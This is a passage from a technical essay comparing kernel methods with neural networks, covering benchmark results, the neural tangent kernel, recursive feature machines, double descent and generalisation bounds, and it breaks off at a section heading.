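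*Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to four datasets. The kernel models used 200,000 random features on TIMIT and 100,000 on the other three datasets, and the networks again had four hidden layers. The table gives test error rates for characters in Cantonese, speech sounds in TIMIT and words in the other two.

| Dataset | Training frames (millions) | Kernel | Network |
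|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 7.7 | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Cantonese | 7.5 | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Broadcast news | 16 | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| TIMIT | 2.3 | 20.4% | 20.5% |

The kernel models needed help to get this close. May and colleagues used three techniques:

- They drew random features in 50 rounds, each time keeping those with the largest trained weights and replacing the rest.
- They wrote the large matrix of output weights as a product of two smaller ones, much as Netflix competitors did with the table of ratings.
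- They decided when to lower the learning rate with a measure that tracked recognition errors better than the training loss did.

The last two techniques also helped the networks, but less. Without any of the techniques, the best kernel model trailed the best network by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on development data for Cantonese, TIMIT and Bengali. For broadcast news, the kernel model didn't fit on the graphics processor without the smaller matrices.

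These techniques also gave up part of what made kernels attractive. Training a product of two matrices is not a convex problem, and choosing random features by how useful they prove is a crude form of feature learning. The networks were plain by the standards of 2017, when the leading speech systems used convolutional and recurrent layers. But it is fairly clear that a kernel method trained on the same speech, with similar hardware, was about as accurate as the kind of network that first displaced Gaussian mixtures. In speech, the computation kernels required and the lack of good large-scale software can explain most of why nobody had used them instead.

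### Millions of points without random features

Random features only approximate a kernel, so a better test would use the kernel itself. *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* (Wang, Pleiss and colleagues, 2019) fitted a Gaussian process to 1,311,539 records of household electricity use with nine inputs each. The full kernel matrix would take up 14 TB at 8 bytes per entry, but the program never stored it. Its solver, conjugate gradients, improves the coefficients step by step and uses the matrix only to multiply vectors, so the program could compute about 6,000 rows at a time, multiply, and discard them.

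Training the exact method took 72 minutes on eight V100 graphics processors, and a one-off computation to speed up later predictions took another 3.4 hours. Its root mean squared error was 0.055 standard deviations of the output. A popular approximation with 1,024 centres took 6.1 hours to train and had an error of 0.084. On three other datasets, the exact method beat the approximations even when it had less than a quarter of their training data.

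The approximation did give better probability forecasts on the electricity data. To keep the calculation stable there, Wang and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.1 for the estimated noise variance, which is far too high for a method whose typical error is 0.055.

In 2020 Giacomo Meanti and colleagues adapted FALKON, the fast Nyström solver described earlier, to run on several graphics processors and handle datasets with billions of points. In 2017 Siyuan Ma and Mikhail Belkin had introduced EigenPro, which speeds up SGD for kernels. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix limits the step size, so directions with small eigenvalues take a very long time to learn. EigenPro estimates the directions with the largest eigenvalues from a sample of the data and damps them. If the eigenvalues are 1,000, 10 and 1, damping the first direction by a factor of 100 allows steps 100 times as large. In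 2019 Ma, Belkin and Like Hui reported that kernel machines trained this way beat deep networks at removing noise from recorded speech.

More recent solvers have returned to using every example as a centre. ASkotch, which Pratik Rathore and colleagues published in 2024, updates one block of coefficients at a time and did better than earlier solvers on a set of 23 large problems. *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) fitted exact Gaussian processes to more than 10 million points. It used kernels that are exactly zero for inputs far enough apart, which let it skip most of the 100 trillion entries in the matrix.

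By about 2020, a simple kernel could handle a dataset of a million examples. But most of these tests compared kernel methods with each other, and many used tables with only a few inputs. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels compares photographs poorly, however many it can handle. On the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, Lu and colleagues got an error of 42.2% with four million random features. Their fully connected network did no better, at 43.3%, but convolutional networks already had errors below 10%. Lu and colleagues left convolutional networks out because their design includes knowledge of images, so a fair test on images required kernels with the same knowledge.

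### How an infinitely wide network becomes a kernel

That knowledge came from networks. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. The network's output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem its values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariances of that distribution define a kernel. Training only the output weights, as in the random-features method, then amounts to regression with that kernel.

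Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the connection to networks in which all the weights learn. The main calculation takes a few lines. Let θ stand for all the weights, f(x) for the network's output, and ∇f(x) for the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. With the loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², gradient descent in very small steps moves the weights at the rate

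dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dθ/dt = −Σ k(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Since k is an inner product, it is a valid kernel. This holds for any network, but normally k changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that if the hidden layers are infinitely wide, k no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. This constant k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If the network's output starts at zero everywhere and the kernel matrix K is invertible, training ends at

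f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with a = K⁻¹ y,

which is kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.

A network with one input and m hidden units shows why k stays constant. Its output is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx), with all the weights drawn from the standard normal distribution. For positive x and x′, half the units are active, and each contributes (wⱼ² + vⱼ²) xx′/m to the kernel. Both squares average 1, so for large m the kernel is xx′. If x and x′ have opposite signs, no unit is active for both and the kernel is 0. Training on the single example x = 1, y = 1 therefore gives f(x) = x for positive inputs and leaves f(x) at 0 for negative inputs.

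With 10,000 units, the output weight of a unit with wⱼ = 1 changes by only about 0.01 during this training. Together, the 10,000 small changes shift the output by 1, but no unit changes enough to matter on its own. The network fits the data without learning new features, a regime theorists call lazy training.

The limit can describe real networks quite well. *Neural Tangents* (2019) introduced software for computing these kernels. In a simple regression example, its exact predictions closely matched those of 100 trained networks with layers 2,048 units wide. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that the predictions of a trained network with rectified units come as close as desired to the kernel's if the network is wide enough, although the required width grows as a power of the number of examples.

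Every network design has its own NTK. Researchers could now compare the same design with and without feature learning.

### The same design as a kernel and as a network

Arora and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They worked out how to compute the kernel of a convolutional network exactly. They trained the networks without batch normalisation, distorted copies of the images or other aids that the kernel lacked. Some designs also used pooling, which here means averaging each feature over all image positions before the last layer. The table shows test accuracy.

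| Layers | Kernel, no pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, pooling | Network, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 66.0% | 64.1% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 11 | 65.9% | 69.5% | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| 21 | 64.1% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 83.3% |

With three layers, the kernels were better than the networks. The three-layer network without pooling never fit all its training images, so some of its deficit was due to poor optimisation. The kernels gained little or nothing beyond six layers, while the networks without pooling kept improving. The best kernel, at 77.4% accuracy, was about 10 points better than any earlier fixed kernel and about 5.5 points worse than the network of the same design.

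Researchers then improved the kernels quickly. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, including Recht, doubled the training set with mirror images and reached 89.8% with a kernel based on Myrtle, a compact convolutional network. In 2023 Adlam, Lee and colleagues raised this to 91.2% in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. They made 20 versions of each training image, a million in all, and spread the kernel computation over many machines. The table compares their kernels on CIFAR-10 with the best results they list for networks of the same type.

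| Design | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling (Myrtle) | 91.2% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the kernel made more than twice as many mistakes as the network. The comparison is still not quite equal, because SGD can use new distortions of each image on every pass, while the kernel had a fixed set of 20.

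The Myrtle kernel was also slow to compute. For all of CIFAR-10, it takes about 300 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel. A million images have 400 times as many pairs as 50,000, so by this measure the 91.2% result required roughly 120,000 processor-hours. The Nyström method reduces the computation by approximating the kernel, but on 1.6 million images, with 50,000 centres, it was still clearly less accurate than the full kernel.

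Adlam and colleagues point out that for ImageNet, at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, each entry of the kernel matrix takes 2,401 times as long to compute as for CIFAR-10. The matrix for 1.2 million images would take about 400 million processor-hours. The earlier estimate that exact kernel ridge regression needed about as much arithmetic as AlexNet assumed a kernel on raw pixels that was quick to compute. A kernel good enough to compete on photographs would have needed vastly more arithmetic than the network.

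Some results favour the kernels. Adlam and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of these images, the Myrtle kernel got 89.5% right and an 18-layer residual network got 89.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 categories, the kernel reached 44.7%, while two modern networks trained without distorted copies of the images got 43.1% and 45.4%. The results show that a kernel can reach the level of a respectable network, but not what feature learning adds, because these networks had different designs from the kernel. The kernels also beat the best published results on three of six tests of predicting how well mutated virus proteins work, and lost on the other three.

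Kernels also do well with very little data. In *A Simple Algorithm For Scaling Up Kernel Methods*, Xu, Kelly and Malamud (2023) used a laptop to run ridge regression on random features of small samples from CIFAR-10. The kernel method was 7.5 points more accurate than a 34-layer residual network with 320 images, but only 1.9 points more accurate with 1,280. The gap narrowed with more data, and the full dataset has about 40 times as many images as the larger sample.

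### Is the gap due to feature learning?

Part of the evidence comes from changing how the networks train. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a large learning rate make a network behave less like its kernel. If feature learning causes the gap, these settings should also improve accuracy. Adlam and colleagues reproduce the relevant results from that study, all obtained with distorted copies of the CIFAR-10 images.

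| Design | Kernel | Network, small learning rate, no weight decay | Network, large learning rate, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

The settings did improve accuracy in all three designs. With pooling, the network was no better than the kernel until it used them. Without pooling, the network was almost 11 points ahead even with a small learning rate. Lee offers a likely reason. Without pooling, using the same detectors at every position gives an infinitely wide network no benefit, so it helps only when the network is narrow enough to be far from that kernel limit.

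The computing time that kernels need explains why nobody entered a strong one in the ImageNet contest, but it does not explain all of the networks' advantage in accuracy on images. Kernels with the same design as the networks still made about twice as many mistakes, even with a huge amount of computing time. Differences in the use of distorted images account for some of this gap, but nobody has measured exactly how much.

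### Barron's comparison with fixed features

Theory had suggested a reason for such a gap long before anyone could measure it. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron compared networks with methods whose features are fixed in advance. He considered functions of d inputs with limited high-frequency content, meaning that the integral of ‖ω‖ |F(ω)| is at most some constant C, where F(ω) is the function's Fourier transform.

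Barron proved that, for any such function, some network with m sigmoid units has a squared error of at most a constant times C²/m over a bounded region. The exponent of m does not depend on d. But if someone must choose m features before knowing the function, and can adjust only their weights afterwards, the squared error for some function in the class is at least of order m^(−2/d).

To halve the squared error, a network needs twice as many units, regardless of the number of inputs, d. A method with fixed features needs 2^(d/2) times as many features, which is 32 times as many for 10 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as many for 100.

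The lower bound applies to kernel regression, with the number of training examples, n, in place of m. Once the training inputs are known, the prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, xᵢ), and the training outputs affect only the weights.

Barron's result guarantees that a good network exists, but training may not find it. The constant C can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. The lower bound applies to the worst function in the class, which may look nothing like the functions in real problems.

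### One direction out of 1,000

Suppose each example has 1,000 independent standard normal inputs and the output is max(0, x₁). The other 999 inputs are irrelevant, but this information isn't built into the learner.

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity by distance. The squared distance between two random examples is about 2,000. If the two have the same x₁, it is only about 2 lower on average, while chance differences in the other inputs typically change it by about 90, so the kernel is almost useless for judging whether two examples have similar outputs.

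Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proved how much data is needed to overcome this. Their theorem covers kernels that treat all directions alike, including the NTKs of fully connected networks. If the inputs spread equally in all d directions, kernel ridge regression needs more than about dˡ examples to learn the part of a function that is a polynomial of degree l. With fewer examples, it learns essentially none of it.

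We can split max(0, x₁) into such parts. The linear part accounts for 73% of the output's variance, the quadratic part for 23%, and parts of degree four and above for the remaining 3%. The theorem applies in the limit of large d, but it suggests roughly the following for 1,000 inputs.

| Examples | Share of the variance that the kernel method misses |
|---|---|
| well under 1,000 | nearly all |
| between 1,000 and 1 million | 27% |
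| between 1 million and 1 trillion | 3% |

The function has no cubic part, so going beyond a billion examples brings no improvement. The method needs a million examples to learn a quadratic function of one variable because the kernel gives the same weight to every direction. It therefore has to estimate about 500,000 coefficients, one for each square and each product of two inputs, even though only x₁² matters.

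A network with a single hidden unit needs to learn only 1,000 weights. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that it can learn such a function from about d log d examples, or around 7,000 here, ignoring constants. The kernel method's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d. A faster solver can't remove this difference, because the kernel method is limited by the number of examples as well as by computing time.

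Networks don't always find the direction so easily. If the output were x₁³ − 3x₁, which has no linear or quadratic part, the loss would be almost flat around a random starting point. In 2021 Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved that SGD on a single unit, using each example once, needs about d² examples for a function like this. Here that is a million, compared with about a billion for the kernel method.

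### When the kernel does nearly as well

If hidden directions were always this damaging, kernels could not have reached 91% on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by letting the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the output depends on d₀ directions, and the inputs' variance is r² times as large in these directions as elsewhere. The kernel method then needs as much data as if the number of inputs were

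d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

In the example above, suppose x₁ had ten times the variance of the other inputs. The effective dimension would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the quadratic part would need around 10,000 examples instead of a million. x₁ would contribute more to every distance, so the kernel would happen to emphasise the right direction. When the important directions dominate the variation strongly enough, the kernel does as well as one given only the relevant inputs.

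Ghorbani and colleagues checked this with about a million artificial examples. Each had 1,024 inputs, and the output was a degree-four polynomial in 16 hidden directions. The kernel's error was much larger than that of a two-layer network and rose quickly as the 16 directions became less prominent. The network's error rose too, though more slowly, which the theory did not explain.

Photographs are a favourable case for kernels because they differ mostly in broad patterns of light and dark, and these patterns are also very informative about what the image shows. To test whether this matters, Ghorbani and colleagues added fine-grained noise to pictures of clothing, in both the training and the test images. The two-layer network and its kernels were about equally accurate on the clean pictures, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster as the noise increased. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the broad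 patterns with random ones, leaving only the fine detail to identify the object. Again the kernel lost accuracy much faster than a small convolutional network.

On synthetic tasks of this kind, unlike in speech, computation is therefore not the main reason that fixed kernels lose. The size of the gap depends on whether the directions that matter are also those in which the data vary most. This probably explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies, since both sides could find datasets that supported them.

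### Recursive feature machines

A kernel method can also learn which directions in the input matter. In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin published in *Science* a way to do this, based on a pattern they had found in trained networks. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, WᵀW shows how strongly the layer responds to each direction in the input. They found that WᵀW is close to proportional to the average gradient outer product, or to a power of it. The average gradient outer product is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over the training examples. It is large in directions along which the prediction changes quickly.

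Researchers have observed this proportionality in trained networks but have proved it only in special cases. Simon and colleagues list it, as the neural feature ansatz, among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

The recursive feature machine applies the same matrix to a kernel. It measures the squared distance between two inputs as (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), where M is a matrix that it learns as follows:

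1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression using the current distance.
3. Compute the gradient g of the fitted function at each training example, and set M to the average of ggᵀ.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a few rounds or when the error on held-out examples stops falling.

There are no layers, so the method needs no backpropagation. The gradient in step 3 comes from differentiating the kernel formula.

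Four training examples are enough to show the effect. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the output is x₁. The kernel is exp(−D/20), where D is the squared distance, and λ = 0. (Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a kernel that falls off with the distance itself, but this one simplifies the arithmetic.) The first fit matches all four outputs, and its gradient at (1, 1) is (0.90, −0.09). The gradient components at the other points have the same sizes but different signs, which cancel in the off-diagonal entries of M. The diagonal entries are 0.816 for x₁ and 0.008 for x₂.

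If we rescale M so that its larger entry is 1, the second input now counts for a hundredth as much in the squared distance. At the new point (1, 3), where the correct output is 1, the first fit predicts 0.70 and the second 0.996. After another round, the weight on the second input is about a millionth.

In the example with 1,000 inputs, a first fit to several thousand examples would capture the linear part of max(0, x₁). The fitted function's gradients would point mostly along x₁, and M would then stretch that direction relative to the others. The second fit would be much easier because the effective dimension would be lower.

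Later work found that the method can learn tasks on which a fixed kernel fails. In 2024, Neil Mallinar and colleagues, including Radhakrishnan and Belkin, trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime. The machines fitted the training examples from the first round, but their accuracy on new examples stayed low for many rounds before rising sharply to near perfect. Neural networks show the same delayed jump, which many researchers had associated with SGD and layers. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy also proved that a linear version of the method can recover low-rank matrices from partial information, the problem that the Netflix competitors had approached with SGD.

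These results strengthen the case that fixed features, not kernels as such, were the handicap on synthetic tasks. The method has more trouble with images. M applies the same change of scale everywhere in the input space, but a cat's ear can appear at any position, so no single weighting of the pixels will pick it out. In 2023 Beaglehole and colleagues addressed this by applying the method to small image patches in several layers. This produced edge detectors much like those in convolutional networks. The machine was considerably more accurate than fixed convolutional kernels, but it needed the convolutions and layers that network designers had introduced.

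Computing time and memory are also problems again. Each round requires fitting a new kernel regression, so five rounds take about five times as long as one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, M has 23 billion entries and takes up about 180 GB. The best results so far are on tabular data, which has far fewer input variables.

The method also loses part of the computational guarantee. Each regression is convex, but there is no general proof that the sequence of rounds reaches the best M. It can fail if the first fit finds nothing useful. If the output in the 1,000-input example were x₁² − 1, several thousand training examples would be too few for the first fit to learn the quadratic part. The gradients would then be mostly noise and would barely distinguish x₁ from the other 999 inputs.

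## Guarantees lost and recovered, 2016 to 2026

Even when a kernel method learns its own features, each round of training ends at a proven optimum. By 2016 neural networks had overtaken other methods in vision and speech without any comparable proof, and theorists were trying to extend the old guarantees to them. They began with generalisation bounds, but a simple experiment showed that the usual approach could not work.

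### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows the networks' accuracy when trained without distorted images or weight decay. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

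| Network | Weights (millions) | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

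The networks memorised labels unrelated to the images, and training took only a few times longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

This rules out any useful bound based on capacity alone. Such a bound limits the gap between training error and true error using only the network's design and the number of examples, so it must hold whatever the labels are. With random labels, the gap for Inception is 90 percentage points, so the bound must also be at least 90 points for the true labels, where the actual gap is 14.

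Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well the best-fitting function in a class matches random +1 or −1 labels on the training inputs, averaged over labellings. A class that can fit every labelling has the maximum complexity, 1, and the resulting bound on the error is at least 100%.

Regularisation does not explain the results either. Inception still reached 85.8% test accuracy without weight decay or randomly cropped images, compared with 89.1% with both. It could also fit random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet could not.

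### Kernel machines also fit noise

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found the same behaviour in kernel machines. They trained kernel classifiers on six real datasets, with no penalty, until the classifiers matched the training labels exactly. The classifiers still predicted well, and stopping training earlier helped little or not at all.

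Belkin and colleagues then corrupted some of the labels. If 80% of the MNIST labels are random, the lowest possible error on equally corrupted test labels is about 72%, because a tenth of the random labels happen to be right. Random guessing has an error of 90%. Kernel machines that had memorised all the corrupted training labels stayed close to the lowest possible error. A bound on the test error would have to fall between 72% and 90% to explain this, and Belkin and colleagues knew of none that could.

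The classical bounds for kernels fail here because they depend on the norm ‖f‖ of the fitted function. Belkin and colleagues proved that if the labels contain noise, any function that fits them with a fixed margin under a Gaussian kernel has a norm of at least

A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants and d is the number of inputs. The usual bounds contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they eventually get worse as the data grow.

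How easily a method fits noise turned out to be a poor guide to how well it predicts. On MNIST, a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), needed 4 passes over the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones. A Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for random ones, yet the two kernels were about equally accurate on new data.

The puzzle therefore applied to kernel methods as well as networks. The guarantees for kernel methods require a suitable penalty, so they do not apply when the user removes it and fits the noise.

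### Double descent and benign overfitting

A small regression shows how a method can fit noise without much harm. We start with 20 examples with output y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard normal numbers. We add junk features, also standard normal but unrelated to y, and fit by least squares. When several solutions fit the data exactly, we choose the one whose junk weights have the smallest sum of squares.

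The table gives averages over many such datasets. The last column leaves out the error of 1 that the noise makes unavoidable.

| Features | Squared error on training data | Extra squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| x and 10 junk features | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| x and 17 junk features | 0.10 | 18 |
| x and 25 junk features | 0 | 4.1 |
| x and 100 junk features | 0 | 0.31 |
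| x and 1,000 junk features | 0 | 0.076 |
| x and 10,000 junk features | 0 | 0.058 |

The error on new data falls, rises to a peak when there are about as many features as examples, and falls again. This is double descent. (With 18 to 20 junk features, the average error is infinite.) For p junk features, with p above 20, the extra error is

(19 + (p − 1)/18) / (p − 20).

Near the peak there is little or no choice of solution, and the weights must be large to reproduce the noise. A typical junk weight is about 1 with 17 junk features, but only about 0.004 with 1,000. Together, these small weights still reproduce the noise in each training example, but a new example has different junk values, and the weights' contributions to its prediction mostly cancel. The fit is then almost as good as one that uses x alone, although its training error is zero. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and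 in 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved when it happens in linear regression. Roughly, the noise must spread over many more weak directions than there are training examples.

In this example the second descent only returns to the earlier low point, because the junk features contain no information. Extra units in a network can be useful, so its error can fall below that point. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin and others, introduced the double descent curve to describe this. According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Belkin and others coined the name and found the effect in random forests, which average many decision trees, as well as in networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites earlier examples, which go back at least to physicists' work in 1989.

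Double descent undermines the traditional advice to stop adding flexibility before the training error reaches zero. But it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network. The regression results depend on knowing the distribution of the features, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

### Bounds for one trained network

A bound can avoid the random-label problem if it depends on the weights that training found. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first numerical bounds on error below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples.

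They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomised network that draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. The user must fix another distribution, P, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The term on the left, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), grows as the two error rates move apart. On the right, KL(Q‖P) measures how much the two distributions differ. It is small if the trained weights stay near their starting values and still work after large random changes.

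Dziugaite and Roy trained networks by SGD to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They centred P on the random initial weights, started Q at the trained weights, and adjusted Q to minimise the bound. For a network with 600 hidden units, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, so the right-hand side was about 0.094. The randomised network's training error was 2.8%, and the largest true error consistent with the inequality was 16.1%.

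Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the measured test errors of the randomised networks were about 3.4%, so the bounds were around five or six times too high. They also don't apply to the original networks, whose weights are fixed. But unlike a capacity bound, this kind of bound distinguishes learning from memorising. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to about 201,000 and the bound exceeded 100%.

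Compression gives a similar bound. Suppose a trained network can be described in B bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. There are at most 2^B such descriptions, so the earlier bound for choosing among M fixed rules applies with M = 2^B. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a description of 10,000 bits gives a margin of 24 percentage points. A million weights stored at 32 bits each give a margin of about 1,360 points, which is useless.

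In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first bounds guaranteeing that large language models do better than guessing. These bounds are still very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses instead of counting its weights. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token, a word or part of a word.

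| Model | Guessing | Measured loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43 | 13.60 |

For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss is equivalent to choosing among 165 equally likely tokens. The bound is equivalent to choosing among 29,000, compared with about 50,000 for random guessing. These bounds used 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11, which is worse than random guessing.

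Bounds are more informative if the model is fixed and the user fits only a prompt to the data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. With 10,000 examples, the same formula gives a margin of about 10 points, but with 100 examples the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces this problem by giving more weight in advance to prompts that are likely to work. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this kind of bound to reinforcement learning.

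For most users, a test set still gives a better guarantee than a bound based on training data. With 10,000 held-out digits, Dziugaite and Roy could limit the true error to about half a percentage point above the measured error. But a bound based on training data may help explain why the network works.

### Schmidt-Hieber's rate

Kernel ridge regression also had a proof that its error falls at the minimax rate on certain smooth problems. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) proved a similar result for deep networks, on a class of problems where many fixed-feature methods do badly.

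He assumed that the true function is a composition of simpler ones, each depending on only a few variables. For example, a function of 100 inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each function in the composition has t inputs and s well-behaved derivatives, with s at least 1, the squared error of a suitable network falls as

n^(−2s/(2s + t)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of original inputs, d, does not appear in the exponent. With s = 2 and t = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. For general functions of 100 inputs with two derivatives, it takes 67 million times as much. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can beat the rate for compositions, except possibly by logarithmic factors.

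For comparison, he analysed wavelets, a fixed set of wave-like features. Suppose the output is h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has bounded slope. As the number of training examples n grows, the network's error falls as n^(−2/3), while a wavelet estimator's falls no faster than n^(−2/(2 + d)). With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data for the network and 64 times as much for wavelets.

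But the theorem assumes that someone has already found a good network. It covers a class of sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, and defines Δ as the expected difference between the training loss of the network that the algorithm returns and the lowest training loss of any network in the class. If Δ is no larger than the optimal rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the returned network achieves that rate. If Δ is larger, the network's error on new data is proportional to Δ, within constant factors.

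Nobody had proved that SGD makes Δ small. Practitioners can't tell from the training loss whether it is small, because the lowest loss in the class is unknown. Finding that lowest loss would require choosing which weights to keep as well as their values, which resembles the earlier problem of choosing the best ten variables from a hundred. In the composition example, with a million training examples, the theorem requires about 1,400 nonzero weights, ignoring constants. SGD normally trains a network with far more weights and does not set most of them to zero.

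The theorem does not cover dense networks, so training one to zero loss does not close this gap. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that networks with too many weights can have almost the lowest possible training loss without achieving the optimal rate. Kernel ridge regression has no such gap, because solving its linear equations gives the exact minimiser that the statistical theorem describes.

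### Convergence of very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent can reach a global minimum of the squared loss if a two-layer network with rectified units is wide enough. They assumed that the initial weights are random and that no two inputs are parallel. The second assumption is necessary because a network of this type without offsets doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot fit arbitrary outputs at both x and 2x.

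The proof uses the neural tangent kernel. If K is its kernel matrix and r is the list of training errors, the earlier formula for gradient descent in very small steps becomes

dr/dt = −K r.

If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some μ > 0, the squared length of r shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt), so the training loss goes to zero. In a wide enough network the weights barely move, so K stays close to its initial value throughout training.

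This proof requires a width that grows as n⁶, and Zou and Gu (2019) noted in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* that results for deep networks needed widths such as n²⁴. For the 60,000 MNIST images, n²⁴ is about 5 × 10¹¹⁴ units, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Later proofs needed much smaller networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduced the requirement to a number of weights proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors. For classification, *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) showed that a width growing only as a power of log n is enough if the limiting kernel separates the classes with a margin.

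The proof by Du and colleagues covers only lazy training, in which the network hardly learns any features. Such a network gains the kernel's computational guarantee, but also its difficulty learning a function that depends on only one of 1,000 directions. In *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin acknowledged that it was still unclear whether this approach could explain how real networks generalise.

Without such conditions, convergence theorems guarantee less. *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent* (2021) proves that, for certain data distributions and target functions, gradient descent with infinitely small steps either diverges or converges to a critical point, which may not be a good solution.

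### Optimal rates with gradient descent

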